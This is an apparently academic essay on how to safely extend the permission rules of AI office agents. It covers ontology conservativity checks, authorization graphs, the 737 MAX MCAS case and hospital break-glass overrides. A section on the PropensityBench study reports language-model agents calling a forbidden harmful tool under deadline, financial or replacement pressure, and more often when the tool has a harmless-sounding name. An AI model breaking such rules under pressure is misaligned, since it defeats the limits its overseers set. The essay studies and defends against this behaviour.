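D(K) = { a ∈ A : σ(a) ∧ ε(a) ∧ π(a) ∧ ι(a) }

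An action a is in the envelope if it passes four tests:

- σ(a): it fits the task as people have defined it.
- ε(a): it rests on acceptable evidence, such as a current policy document.
- π(a): it follows a permitted method.
- ι(a): the agent has the authority to do it.

Inside the envelope, the agent may act without asking. At the boundary, it must ask. Outside the envelope, it must refer the decision to someone else or do nothing.

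Armesto and Kolb illustrate this with an agent that rebooks business trips. If the trip is domestic, the cabin class stays the same and the fare rises by no more than a fixed amount, the agent may act alone to reserve a fare and draft a message to the traveller, but it may not buy a ticket. It asks if the increase is close to the limit, and passes international trips to a person. Nobody has to list every possible flight. Tightening any of the four tests can only narrow what the agent may do, as long as nobody adds a tool or a role.

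A sequence of steps can also fall outside the envelope even when each step is inside it. A company might let the same person draft payments and approve them, but not approve a payment they drafted. Armesto and Kolb therefore add a condition on whole sequences, which covers the order of steps, their combined risk and who approved them.

The agent often can't be certain that an action passes the tests, because it has to interpret ordinary language and imperfect records. In a second version of the envelope, the agent may act only if

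Pr[σ(a) ∧ ε(a) ∧ π(a) ∧ ι(a)] ≥ α(R(a))

where R(a) measures how serious the action is and α is a required level of confidence that never falls as R(a) rises. Correcting a typing error might need 80% confidence, and sending files outside the company 99%.

Requiring all four conditions at once is strict because the agent's doubts about each one compound. If the agent is 97% sure of each, and the four are independent, it is only 0.97⁴ ≈ 89% sure that all of them hold. To be 99% sure overall, it would need to be about 99.75% sure of each. It would then have to ask about most serious actions unless its records were very clear. The formula also depends on accurate probabilities, so an agent that misreads consent the way auto mode's classifier does will overestimate its authority and act too confidently.

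Armesto and Kolb distinguish a bad answer from what they call misclosure, in which the answer may be good but the agent lacks the authority, evidence or agreed method to act on it. They predict that when these conditions are unclear, clarifying them will help more than giving the agent extra time to think. They propose experiments to test this but have run none. Both are executives of Taller Technologies, which develops two systems the paper uses as examples, so they have a commercial interest in the approach. They acknowledge that a bad policy can authorize a harmful action, that some norms are unwritten or disputed, and that too many conditions can make an agent unusable.

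An envelope for the archive could be quite short. Suppose the IT department had approved this rule in January:

The agent may copy archive files to any storage provider that has a signed contract with the company, and may not delete the originals.

The agent could then find the signed contract and start copying on Wednesday, even though nobody had named the provider in January. Ruling out deletion limits the damage if some files arrive incomplete. But somebody at the company had to foresee that it might change providers, and the rule still has gaps. Like the rule that checked only for locks, it doesn't cover court orders.

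## How can a specification be extended without losing its guarantees?

The January rule about storage providers doesn't cover court orders, so somebody will have to add to it. An addition that fills one gap can also change verdicts that already follow from the specification. How it changes them depends on whether the addition is a fact, a rule, a category or an operation.

A new fact can settle an open question and, under the closed-world assumption, overturn an earlier answer. For example, if the legal department records a lock on a contract, the office agent may no longer move it. A new rule changes the answers for a whole class of cases. Under default deny, a new permission allows actions that were previously refused. If denials take precedence, a new prohibition blocks any action it covers, even one that an existing permission allows.

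A new category changes nothing if it only names things the specification could already describe, such as "old contract" for a contract signed before 2015. But if somebody places a new category under an existing one, the existing category's rules apply to everything in the new one, even though they were written for other things. A new operation doesn't change the permissions for existing operations, but it can make the agent wrong about the facts those permissions depend on. For instance, if the agent gains a command that deletes expired files and nobody adds deletion to the successor-state axiom, it may report that a deleted file is still in its store.

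### Checking that old conclusions stay the same

Logicians have a test for whether an addition leaves old conclusions alone, and Ghilardi, Lutz and Wolter (2006), in *Did I Damage my Ontology?*, applied it to ontologies. Write O for the old ontology, N for the new axioms, and C ⊑ D for "every C is a D". The enlarged ontology O ∪ N is a conservative extension of O if, for all categories C and D that O's vocabulary can describe,

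O ∪ N entails C ⊑ D if and only if O entails C ⊑ D

Adding axioms never removes such a conclusion, so the test fails only if N produces a new one. In that case there is always a witness, meaning a description that something could fit before N is added but nothing can fit afterwards.

In one example, an ontology of web services includes a kind of service that takes an integer and an array as inputs. A developer adds that this kind of service also takes a user ID, which is neither an integer nor an array. The extension is not conservative. The witness is a service of this kind whose inputs are all integers or arrays, which the old ontology allowed but the new one rules out. The developer can look at the witness and decide whether they meant to exclude such services.

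The test matters most for large ontologies, where nobody can check the effects of an addition by reading. *Inseparability and Conservative Extensions of Description Logic Ontologies* (Botoeva, Konev and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of adding 50 categories to SNOMED CT, a healthcare ontology with more than 300,000. To use the test on permissions, the company can make "permitted move" a category and write "every move between internal stores is a permitted move" as an ordinary axiom.

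In the worst case, an exponential procedure may need about 2ⁿ steps to check an input of size n, and a doubly exponential one about 2 to the power of 2ⁿ. For n = 5, that is 32 steps compared with more than four billion. The number of steps depends on the description logic. EL can combine categories only with "and" and "has some", while ALC also has "or", "not" and "has only".

| Description logic | Worst-case cost of the check |
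|---|---|
| EL without circular definitions | Polynomial |
| EL | Exponential |
| ALC | Doubly exponential |
| ALC with counting and inverse relations | Doubly exponential |
| The same, with categories that list individuals by name | No algorithm exists |

*Conservative Extensions in the Lightweight Description Logic EL* (Lutz and Wolter) gives the result for full EL, and *Conservative Extensions in Expressive Description Logics* (Lutz, Walther and Wolter, 2007) gives the results in the last two rows. The last row matters in practice because a definition such as "an internal store is the finance store, the legal store or the old archive" lists individuals by name. Keeping to Horn axioms, which protected Reiter's databases from contradiction, doesn't make the check easy to compute either. *Conservative Extensions in Horn Description Logics with Inverse Roles* (Jung, Lutz and colleagues, 2020)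 shows that the check is still doubly exponential in many Horn logics that allow inverse relations.

Small additions are easier to check. Ghilardi and colleagues show that in ALC, the check takes time doubly exponential in the size of the addition but only singly exponential in the size of the old ontology. Ordinary reasoning in ALC also takes exponential time in the worst case, so checking a short addition to a long ontology is not much harder than using the ontology. If the addition introduces no new terms, the check reduces to one ordinary query that existing reasoners can handle.

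The result also depends on what the logic can express. Suppose an ontology states that every archive has a backup, and someone adds that every archive has one encrypted backup and one unencrypted backup. The old vocabulary is now enough to state a new conclusion, that every archive has at least two backups. But ALC cannot express "at least two", so a check in ALC finds no new conclusions in the old vocabulary.

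### Patch A: the provider's store is an internal store

Suppose the office agent's specification contains two axioms and a check:

- Every move from one internal store to another is a permitted move.
- Only employees can read the files in an internal store.
- Before a file goes to any other kind of store, the record must show that the file is not a payroll record.

To get the archive moved, somebody introduces the term "provider store", adds Patch A, "every provider store is an internal store", and records the new provider's space as a provider store.

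Patch A is conservative. Any situation that fits the old ontology also fits the patched one if we suppose that it contains no provider stores, so the patch rules out nothing that the old terms can describe. Recording the rented space adds one more internal store but implies nothing new about internal stores in general. Under the closed-world assumption, the patch overturns the old conclusion that the listed stores are the only internal ones, but the definition of a conservative extension doesn't count conclusions drawn from missing facts.

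The old verdicts don't change, but everything the specification permits or assumes for internal stores now applies to the new store. The agent may move any file to the provider, including files unrelated to the archive. A reasoner will also conclude that only employees can read the files kept there. If the provider's technicians can read them too, that conclusion is false, and an auditor who asks which files outsiders can read will get an answer that wrongly omits these files. The payroll check never runs for the new store, because it applies only to stores that are not internal.

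A narrower patch could create a category of approved outside stores and allow the agent to copy archive files there after the payroll check. This patch is also conservative, so the test gives the company no reason to prefer it to Patch A.

### Patch B: archive files are never payroll records

Suppose the company chooses the narrower patch. For each archive file, the record must now show that the file is not a payroll record. Many of the files are scans without labels, so the record shows nothing either way and the move stalls. Somebody who remembers the archive as a collection of contracts and invoices adds Patch B:

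ArchiveFile ⊑ ¬PayrollRecord

In words, no archive file is a payroll record. Both terms were already in the ontology, and the old axioms didn't rule out a file that was both. The patch therefore adds a conclusion in the old vocabulary and is not conservative. Because it introduces no new terms, a single query to a reasoner can check this by testing whether anything could be both under the old ontology. Such a file is possible, and it is the witness.

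With Patch B, the payroll check still runs on every archive file, but every file passes without anyone having to inspect its contents. If the archive contains ten years of payslips, the agent will upload them, with a proof for each that it is not a payroll record. If someone had labelled even one of them as a payroll record, the patch would have contradicted the label, and a reasoner could have reported the contradiction.

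The payroll check worked before the patch only because it read missing labels under the open-world assumption.

Both patches let payroll records reach the provider, but the conservativity test flags only Patch B. A conservative extension preserves the verdicts the specification already gives, but its new verdicts can still be wrong. An extension can also fail the test without being a mistake. If the specification had omitted that contracts are confidential, adding "every contract is a confidential file" would change old conclusions and improve the specification.

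Ghilardi and colleagues allow for this with a version of the test that protects only a chosen part of the vocabulary. For instance, the company could protect "payroll record" and "confidential file" and let other terms change. This version needs more computation, which can grow doubly exponentially with the size of the old ontology even when the addition is a single fixed axiom.

### Stricter conditions and new tools

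A company that cannot foresee what a patch will allow might decide only ever to tighten its rules. Armesto and Kolb prove that this works for a delegation envelope under one condition. Let D be the set of actions that pass the envelope's four tests, and let D′ be the set after a revision. If the set of available actions stays the same and each revised test implies the old one, then

D′ ⊆ D

This holds because any action in D′ passes every revised test, so it also passes every old one and was already in D. For example, the company could add to the January rule that the provider must keep its servers in the same country. The agent would then be allowed to copy to fewer providers, and nothing previously forbidden would become permitted.

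The result no longer holds if somebody adds an action, a role or a tool. Suppose the IT department gives the agent a "sync" command on the same day the company tightens the rule. Sync makes the provider's copy match the original, so it deletes any files from the copy that are missing from the original. The January rule forbids deleting the originals but doesn't mention the copies, so sync may pass all four tests. If it does, D′ contains an action that was not in D, even though every rule is at least as strict as before.

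A new role can have the same effect because Armesto and Kolb define an action partly by who performs it. An upload the agent makes as "records manager" is a different action from the same upload made as "assistant", and it may pass a test of authority that the other fails. Splitting an action into safer parts also adds actions. If the company forbids moving files to a provider but allows copying them there, an agent that could only move files gains a permitted action when it learns to copy.

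Tightening can also remove a safe option, such as saving a copy of the archive in an internal store before Friday.

### Revising probabilities after a discovery

Some specifications also rest on estimates, such as the confidence that an envelope requires before a serious action. Ordinary Bayesian learning revises these estimates by using new evidence to rule out possibilities from a fixed set, so it cannot add one that nobody had considered.

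In *Reverse Bayesianism*, Karni and Vierø (2010) describe how beliefs might change when the set grows. They distinguish between discovering a new consequence, a new act, and a new link between a known act and a known consequence. Columbus found a new consequence of sailing west, and physicists who built a nuclear reactor found a new way to produce energy. French doctors in Panama missed a link of the third kind when they stood the legs of hospital beds in bowls of water to keep ants away, and the bowls bred the mosquitoes that carry yellow fever.

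Their rule is to keep the old ratios. If s and t are two possibilities that the decision-maker already took seriously, with probability π before the discovery and π′ after it, then

π(s) / π(t) = π′(s) / π′(t)

Suppose the company thinks an unlabelled archive file is a contract with probability 60%, an invoice with 30% and a payroll record with 10%. Somebody remembers that the company doctor also used the archive, so the file could be a medical note. If the company gives that possibility 20%, the other three share the remaining 80% in the old proportions and become 48%, 24% and 8%.

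The rule doesn't determine the 20%. Karni and Vierø accept this and reply that ordinary Bayesian theory doesn't determine the starting probabilities either. Chakravarty, Kelsey and Teitelbaum (2021), in *Reverse Bayesianism and Act Independence*, restrict the possible values further by assuming that the outcomes of different acts are independent. Suppose the company thinks that emailing a file has a 10% chance of leaking it, then discovers that copying the file has a 5% chance of leaking it too. Under independence, the probability that both actions would leak the file is 0.5%. That figure is too low if both leaks come from the same badly configured mail server.

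The main objection is that a new possibility can be evidence about the old ones. Steele and Stefánsson, in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, imagine someone who sees their partner, who had claimed to be working late, enter their best friend's house. An affair seems much more likely than mere friendship. Another friend then suggests that the two may be planning a surprise party. That possibility had not occurred to the person, and it should lower the probability of an affair relative to that of friendship.

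The same could happen with the list of internal stores. The company may think somebody more likely listed the old provider by mistake than on purpose. If a colleague then points out that the provider may once have been a subsidiary, a deliberate entry becomes more plausible relative to a mistake. Keeping the old ratio between the two probabilities would ignore the most useful part of the discovery.

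A defender can split the change into two steps, first adding the new possibility while keeping the old ratios, then learning from it in the ordinary way. Steele and Stefánsson object that nothing happens between the steps to explain the second. Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, also separates two stages, but argues that we must explain how the set of possibilities changes before we can say how beliefs should extend to the new set. When extending a specification, keeping the old ratios seems a reasonable starting point if the new possibility has no bearing on the old ones, which someone who knows the subject has to judge.

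### When the categories no longer fit

Discoveries can also undermine the categories used to define a goal. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, gives the example of an agent that must keep a region at a certain temperature, defined by the movement of atoms. If the agent replaces its classical physics with quantum physics, its new model may contain no clearly defined atoms, which would leave the goal without a definite meaning. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis.

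The proposed solution is to translate the new model's states into the old ones and then apply the old goal. If U gives the value of each state in the old model O₀, and φ maps each state of the new model O₁ to states of O₀, then the value of a new state x is

U(φ(x))

If the map φ is uncertain, it gives a probability for each old state, and the agent averages over those states. A program chooses φ together with a map in the opposite direction, adjusting both until each model predicts the other's behaviour and observations as closely as possible.

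De Blanc tested this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four squares and wants to stand at the right-hand end. The corridor turns out to have five squares. The best map from ten runs matched each old end with the corresponding new end and divided the new centre square about equally between the two old middle squares. The right-hand end kept its value of 1 and every other square had a value of 0, which is the intuitive answer.

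De Blanc describes the method as ad hoc, limited to finite-state models, and too slow for large ones. A more basic objection, at least for permissions, is that it matches states only by how they behave and ignores their labels. An agent can list, read and write files in a rented store just as it can in an internal one, so a map based on behaviour would probably match the two, repeating the mistake in Patch A. The company cares about who owns each store and who else can read it, which the agent may never observe.

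Averaging also suits goals better than permissions. If the corridor agent had wanted to stand on the second square, averaging would have given the new middle square a value of about one half, but a move cannot be half permitted. When the company wrote "internal store", it owned, controlled and housed all its stores, so nobody had to decide which of these made a store internal. Rented storage meets some of these conditions but not others, so somebody with authority over the rule has to decide which ones count.

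### Comparing versions and replaying old cases

Keeping every version of a specification lets people see what changed and go back if necessary. Botoeva and colleagues distinguish three ways of comparing versions. A syntactic comparison finds changed text, a structural one finds changes in the arrangement of categories, and a logical one finds changed conclusions. *Logical Difference Computation with CEX2.5*, by Konev, Ludwig and Wolter, describes a working tool for logical comparison, which they tested on versions of a large cancer ontology. The tool handles specifications written in the description logic EL, with a few additions, as long as their definitions are not circular.

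A logical comparison limited to the old vocabulary would detect Patch B but not Patch A. To catch Patch A, somebody also has to list what the extended specification implies about each new term, such as "the agent may move payroll files to a provider store" and "only employees can read a provider store". A person who knows the provider could immediately reject the second statement.

Regression tests check individual cases. The company saves past requests with their intended verdicts and reruns them after every change. The agent should refuse "Upload a payslip from the archive", and this test would expose Patch B if the saved payslip had no label. Old tests cannot expose Patch A because none of them mentions a provider store. Whoever adds a category or a tool therefore has to write new tests for it, including requests that the agent should refuse.

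If a language model interprets the rules, rewording them can also change which actions it permits. Armesto and Kolb propose measuring this by rewriting the rules without changing their meaning and comparing the actions each version permits. If 100 actions are permitted by at least one version, and the two versions disagree on ten of them, the stability is 1 − 10/100 = 90%.

Some systems revise their own rules. *SafeCoEvo* (Cheng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) updates an agent's permission policy and four other sets of written safety guidance after each task, and the changes apply only to later tasks. Over 1,024 benchmark tasks, revising the guidance cut unsafe outcomes from 28.4% to 18.0% and raised task success from 43.8% to 75.2%. But the benchmark graded every task, so the system received a reliable report of each unsafe outcome, whereas an office agent would learn only from harm that somebody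 noticed.

### Keeping the approvals that still hold

A user's instructions can also change during a task. An agent that keeps all its old approvals may act on one that no longer applies, but discarding them all means asking the same questions again. *Authorization Closure Graph* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, September 2026) proposes discarding only the approvals that a change affects.

One system stores approvals, facts and the results derived from them as points in a graph whose arrows show which depend on which. Each point has a version number. Suppose a user is booking flights for passengers A and B and sets a limit of $100 for B, whose fare is $80. B's payment depends on both the fare and the limit. If the fare rises to $120, the system marks the old payment as out of date and recalculates it. Because the new payment exceeds the limit, the system asks the user to raise B's limit, and it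 leaves the approvals for A unchanged.

Six operations can change the graph:

- "Commit" records an instruction from the user.
- "Group" covers a fixed set of actions that the user approves together.
- "Revise" replaces an approval.
- "Revoke" withdraws one.
- "Observe" records a fact from a trusted source.
- "Confirm" records approval of an action and its disclosed consequences.

Only a trusted source can trigger "observe", and only the user can trigger the other five. The user must confirm some consequences separately, such as losing $152 by paying a $348 fare with a $500 certificate that gives no change.

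Before an action runs, the system authorizes it, blocks it or asks for a "minimal repair". It blocks an action that breaks a business rule the user cannot override. If a fact or an approval is missing, it looks up the fact or asks the user for the approval, and skips any item that would follow automatically from another. Immediately before the action runs, the system checks that nothing its decision relied on has changed.

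Wang and colleagues tested three models on 50 airline tasks and 114 retail tasks, which makes 492 runs for each method. Without protection, the agents took an unsafe action in 75 runs. Three earlier defences reduced this to between 41 and 45, and the graph reduced it to eight. Agents using the graph completed at least as many tasks as unprotected agents in five of the six combinations of model and task type. In the sixth, DeepSeek-V4-Flash on retail tasks, success fell from 87.7% to 85.1%.

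On the airline tasks, the researchers also varied how much authority the system discarded after a change and how much it requested. The table gives the number of runs with an unsafe action, out of 150.

| After a change | Asks for everything missing | Asks for the minimal repair |
|---|---|---|
| Discards all approvals | 18 | 21 |
| Discards only affected approvals | 16 | 6 |

Neither feature helped much without the other, though the counts are small. A further test, ClosureBench (unrelated to the benchmark by Belardinelli and colleagues), replayed recorded actions after changing the permissions or facts behind them. An agent that reused old approvals acted unsafely in 702 cases. Starting again from scratch caused no unsafe actions, but completed only 25% of cases with at most four missing items supplied. The graph also caused no unsafe actions, and completed 91.7%. ClosureBench followed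 fixed rules, and a language model played the user in the airline and retail tasks, so neither shows how often real people change their instructions or misunderstand a question.

The office agent could use such a graph if the company switched providers on Thursday. Approval of the old provider, and of every upload planned around that choice, would lapse, but permission to compress the files would remain. However, the graph follows only the dependencies a developer has written into its rules, and Wang and colleagues stress that somebody must check those rules whenever the agent gains a tool. If the rules don't link uploads to court orders, a new court order won't cancel anything. If they class the provider's space as an internal store, as Patch A does, the system will authorize the upload of a payroll file without asking anyone.

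## What safety is lost when a specification is extended against a deadline?

Checking an extension takes time, and people often extend a specification because they are short of time. If the office agent reports on Friday that no rule covers the new provider, somebody can take a minute to add the provider to the list of internal stores. The agent can then start uploading even if nobody does the slower work that makes an extension safe. Four steps are especially easy to skip.

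| Step | What can happen without it |
|---|---|
| Checking old verdicts | The agent does something it used to refuse, such as uploading a payslip, although nobody decided that it should. |
| Re-examining hazards | Safeguards that suited a narrow permission turn out too weak for a broader one. |
| Telling people who rely on the old meaning | An auditor still assumes that only employees can read an "internal" store. |
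| Setting an end date | A permission for one emergency stays in force after everyone has forgotten the reason. |

Research on extending ontologies seems to have paid little attention to deadlines. *OntoExtend* (2026), for example, used language models to write additions to existing ontologies and checked the results for common modelling mistakes. The additions introduced none that the checking tool classed as critical or important. Drafting may become quick, but checking for unconnected terms or duplicate categories doesn't show whether a company wanted a new permission. The evidence on haste comes from related cases.

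The closest broad evidence is about software. *Time Pressure in Software Engineering* (2019) reviewed 102 papers and found that most of the high-quality studies reported higher productivity and lower quality under time pressure. *Reviewing Literature on Time Pressure in Software Engineering and Related Professions* (2017) drew on 1,270 papers. It lists findings that people communicate less as a deadline approaches, that time pressure causes more errors in complex tasks than in simple ones, and that it harms experienced workers less. It also suggests that a soft deadline, where a feature can wait for the next release, may do less harm or none. These findings make it likely that a hurried extension will contain more mistakes and that fewer people will hear about it, but they don't show how often the result is dangerous.

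### How MCAS outgrew its safety assessment

The Boeing 737 MAX is a well-documented case of an aircraft with a system that was given more power late in development, while its safety documents were not updated to match. Two of these aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing all 346 people on board. The fullest account used here is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). Staff of the committee's Democratic majority wrote it, and Republicans on the committee called it "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. However, much of it rests on Boeing's internal documents and other official investigations.

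The MAX had larger engines than the previous 737, in a different position, which made it less stable in some conditions. Boeing therefore added software called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System), which could push the nose down by moving the horizontal stabilizer, a surface at the tail. The aircraft had two sensors for the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air, but MCAS acted on readings from only one of them on each flight.

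In the original design, MCAS could act only at higher speeds, in conditions that airline passengers would not normally experience, and could move the stabilizer by at most 0.6 degrees. Test pilots then found that the aircraft handled poorly near a stall at lower speeds. To address this, Boeing let MCAS act at lower speeds too and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees in March 2016, a year before certification. The change also meant that a false sensor reading could do much more harm.

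In *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), the Joint Authorities Technical Review, an international panel, examined the aircraft's certification. The House committee quotes the panel's finding that Boeing had not updated the certification plans or the preliminary system safety assessment to describe the expansion of MCAS to low speeds. Shepardson and Freed (2019), in *FAA failed to properly review 737 MAX jet anti-stall system*, report the panel's related finding that MCAS was never evaluated as a complete and integrated function in the certification documents.

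The panel believed that fuller information would probably have changed the review by the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). FAA staff would likely have required an "issue paper" on the new use of the stabilizer. That paper would likely have identified the danger that the stabilizer could overpower the elevator, the surface pilots use to raise or lower the nose. Certification produced 88 issue papers on the aircraft, but none specifically on MCAS.

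Boeing's engineers had recognized some of the hazard. In a 2012 simulator test, a pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation and found the condition "catastrophic". Federal guidance assumes a response within four seconds. In December 2015, an engineer asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor, and in June 2016 he or she raised concerns about repeated activation. Boeing later said its experts had discussed repeated activations caused by a faulty sensor and had decided that pilots could manage them with familiar techniques. The safety of the more powerful system therefore depended heavily on how pilots would respond.

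Most of those pilots did not know that MCAS existed. At 8 a.m. on 30 March 2016, two senior managers approved the redesign. At 11:16 a.m., Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737 asked an FAA official to approve removing MCAS from the flight manual and training material. The official approved this without knowing about the redesign. The House committee could not determine whether the chief technical pilot knew about it.

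The name also hid how new the system was. In 2013, Boeing employees planned to describe MCAS to outsiders as an addition to Speed Trim, an existing function. They warned in their notes that emphasizing its novelty might bring a "greater certification and training impact". Like the patch that classified a provider's store as internal, this description put something new into an old category and encouraged people to treat it like the things already there. The committee considered the description technically accurate, but Indonesian accident investigators pointed out that a crew unaware of MCAS might mistake its action for that of Speed Trim, which moved the stabilizer more slowly.

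Boeing disputes that it hid the system. It told the committee that employees had repeatedly mentioned MCAS to regulators by name and described it as new, that they had disclosed its expansion to low speeds "on numerous occasions", and that FAA staff had observed the expanded version during test flights. The committee accepts that some communications included the new range. But telling some people at a regulator is different from updating the document that everyone else will use, and the official who approved the manual change was among those who did not know.

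On the first flight that crashed, a faulty sensor reading made MCAS push the nose down more than 20 times while the pilots tried to raise it. On the second, MCAS activated four times. The same aircraft had the same fault the evening before the first crash. A third pilot in the cockpit recognized what was happening, and the crew cut the electrical power to the stabilizer and landed safely. The captain's log entry didn't mention the switches they had used, so the next crew lacked information that might have saved them.

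An earlier version of MCAS, on a US Air Force tanker, had tighter limits than the version on the MAX. It could move the stabilizer only once per activation, took readings from at least two sensors, and switched off when a pilot pulled back on the stick. The tanker's record therefore couldn't show that the MAX version was safe, even though both had the same name.

### How much of this was haste?

Boeing developed the MAX under pressure to compete with a new Airbus model, and senior staff kept a countdown clock in their conference room. In 2012, Boeing cut 2,000 work hours from regression testing of the aircraft's electronics to save money. In a 2016 survey of the Boeing employees who acted on the FAA's behalf, 39% of respondents perceived "undue pressure". AIN's *Review Panel Faults FAA, Boeing in Max Certification Report* (2019) reported that the international panel also cited "undue pressures".

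The safety assessment also fell behind the design. This is documented, but that the schedule caused it is a plausible inference. Employees recorded cost, certification and training as the reasons for playing down MCAS, and the cut in testing came more than three years before the redesign. A programme manager described the clock as marking the first time the aircraft was powered up and its first flight, which does little to explain why one document stayed out of date.

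The rules may also explain why Boeing could expand MCAS without updating every assessment. After the first crash, the FAA reviewed its oversight of MCAS in a draft report and found gaps in what Boeing had provided, but no "noncompliances". If the rules allowed this, it could have happened on a relaxed schedule too. A company that wants to avoid it would have to withhold the new permission until the new assessment is done, because a deadline gives people a reason to skip optional steps.

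The FAA also did less of the review itself near the end. By November 2016, it had delegated 79 of the 91 certification plans to Boeing. It had kept the approval of two safety analyses that covered MCAS, but it delegated one in December. In January 2017, it rejected the other because some information needed correcting, and at the same time delegated its approval to Boeing. It certified the aircraft in March. The dates don't prove that the FAA delegated this work out of haste, but the January decision removed the last independent check on the corrected analysis.

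### When the exception becomes routine

MCAS was a permanent change, whereas hospitals provide evidence about exceptions that people make one at a time. Many hospital record systems have a "break-glass" function that lets staff override a refusal in an emergency and logs the override.

*A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems* (Røstad and Edsberg, 2006) examined the access logs of a hospital that relied heavily on such exceptions. It found that staff used them too often and too widely for them to still count as exceptions. *Access Control in Healthcare Information Systems*, a doctoral thesis, argues that care is often unpredictable and hard to fit to strict rules. Staff may therefore have needed records that their ordinary permissions did not cover, and were not necessarily prying.

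An override is acceptable because somebody can examine it later, and routine use weakens that safeguard. A reviewer can ask about each override if a hospital has five a day, but if it has 5,000, an employee looking up a neighbour's records is hard to find among thousands of colleagues treating patients. Reviewing a small sample would probably miss that employee.

Frequent exceptions also suggest that the specification is missing a permission. If nurses on one ward override the same refusal every night, the hospital should consider giving them the permission through its normal process, with the usual checks, so that emergency overrides become rare again. Likewise, if the company has to give its office agent emergency permission to use the same provider every week, it needs to properly extend the agent's ordinary rules.

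### Agents under pressure

A deadline can also affect the agent, which may work around a refusal instead of waiting for someone to extend the specification. *PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) tested this on twelve language models in 979 scenarios, which simulated jobs involving cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and agents that might spread copies of themselves. It ran each scenario with six kinds of pressure.

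In each scenario, the agent had a safe tool and a forbidden one. Its instructions said that either would complete the task, and described the serious harm the forbidden tool would cause. The safe tool always failed, with an error message saying that the fault lay elsewhere in the system, so that the agent wouldn't spend time trying to fix its own call.

After an opening round without pressure, the agent received up to twelve increasingly severe messages from increasingly senior people. For time pressure, the deadline shrank from more than six months away to less than an hour away. The agent had up to twelve turns after each message. The run ended when the agent used the forbidden tool or the messages ran out. The table gives the share of scenarios in which it used that tool.

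| Model | Without pressure | With pressure |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 2.2% | 10.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.6% | 12.2% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.7% | 77.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.1% | 79.0% |
| Average of all twelve | 18.6% | 46.9% |

The increase can't all be attributed to pressure. The figures without pressure seem to cover only the first round of the same runs, while those with pressure cover up to thirteen rounds. An agent in a longer run has more chances to choose the forbidden tool and has seen the safe one fail more often. A fairer comparison would give another group of agents the same number of rounds with neutral messages.

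The timing of the forbidden calls gives mixed evidence about the effect of pressure. Some models made most of their forbidden calls straight after a pressure message (more than 90% for GPT-4o and Qwen 3 8B), which suggests that the messages mattered. But on average the first and mildest message accounted for 23% of forbidden calls, more than any later one. Mild pressure after repeated failures may have been enough, or the agents most willing to break the rule may have done so early, leaving fewer to fail under the severe messages.

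The effect of a deadline is harder still to isolate. Agents under time pressure used the forbidden tool in 46.4% of scenarios, but the rates for all six kinds of pressure, including financial losses and threats to replace the agent, fell between 42.8% and 49.0%. The messages about time also mentioned the consequences of delay and how closely somebody was watching. The experiment therefore gives some evidence that pressure in general makes agents break rules, but almost none that deadlines are worse than other kinds of pressure.

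When the researchers asked the models directly whether they were allowed to use the forbidden tool, the models answered correctly more than 99% of the time, so stating the rule more clearly would probably not have helped much. Removing the tool would have helped, because an agent cannot call a tool that its harness doesn't offer. This is a reason to enforce refusals outside the model when a task has a deadline, and to be wary of modes such as AC4A's YOLO, which grant missing permissions automatically.

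Giving the forbidden tool a harmless-sounding name also raised its average use from 46.9% to 64.2%, although the instructions still identified the tool and its dangers. For o4-mini, the rate rose from 15.8% to 59.3%. Calling a rented store "internal" might similarly make an agent less cautious.

The tested models date from 2025 or earlier, so these rates may not hold for the strongest agents of 2026. The rates also vary widely between models, so the average may not apply to any particular agent.

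### Making a hurried extension smaller

Waiting for every check can also do harm. Massacci made this point about machines that keep running after a refusal, and it is obvious in a hospital, where a doctor may need a record before anyone can approve the request. According to the thesis on healthcare systems, access to information comes before privacy in a crisis. In the office, the company may lose the whole archive while it waits. It therefore needs a way to extend a specification quickly without dropping all four steps.

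The most direct remedy for a missing end date is to make the grant temporary. If the company makes ten emergency grants a year and nobody ever removes one, 30 are in force after three years. If each lasts a week, an average of 10 × 1/52, or about 0.2, are in force at any time. The program that enforces permissions should end the grant itself, since a reminder works only if somebody has time to act on it.

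An end date on a grant limits how long a mistake can continue, but an agent can leak a file in the first minute. People may also come to renew the grant every week out of habit, as hospital staff may come to use an override out of habit. Each renewal should therefore require a reason and, after the second or third time, a proper extension of the specification.

Starting with reversible steps, such as copying files without deleting the originals, limits the damage that a temporary grant can do. But sending a readable file to an outside provider discloses it, and deleting the copy later does not undo that. If the company encrypts the files first and keeps the key, the provider can't read them. This makes a wrong upload much less serious, though the company must then not lose the key.

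Review afterwards is the weakest of these remedies when it stands alone. It works only if the harm is small or repairable and the reviewer has time to look properly. Reviewers tire over a long series of requests, as the Claude Code experiment showed. Review after harm can also come too late, as it did with the 737 MAX. Boeing sent pilots a bulletin eight days after the first crash, and the FAA issued an emergency directive the next day, but neither mentioned MCAS. Boeing described the system in a message to airlines on 10 November. The aircraft kept flying, and a second one crashed four months later.

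A review is more useful if the permission expires unless the reviewer renews it. If an overworked reviewer does nothing, the agent loses the permission, whereas a permanent grant would leave the risk in place.

### Friday at three o'clock

Suppose it is now 3 p.m. on Friday and the old provider will delete the archive at midnight. The company's own stores have room for about a third of it. The manager suggests adding the new provider to the list of internal stores. The head of IT, who has authority over the list, refuses and writes a narrower rule:

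Until 6 p.m. on Monday, the office agent may copy a file from the archive to the new provider's store if the record shows that the file is not a payroll record. It may not delete, overwrite or share any file there.

The IT department gives the agent a copying tool that accepts only this destination, encrypts each file with a key the company keeps, and stops working when the grant ends. It also makes the archive read-only until the move is over.

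An engineer then replays the company's saved requests. The agent still refuses to upload an unlabelled payslip, because the new rule keeps the payroll check. The engineer adds two new requests, one to upload a file from the finance store and one to delete a file at the provider, and the agent refuses both. This takes ten minutes. A full logical comparison of the old and new specifications can wait until Monday, since the rule covers one source and one destination and applies for only three days.

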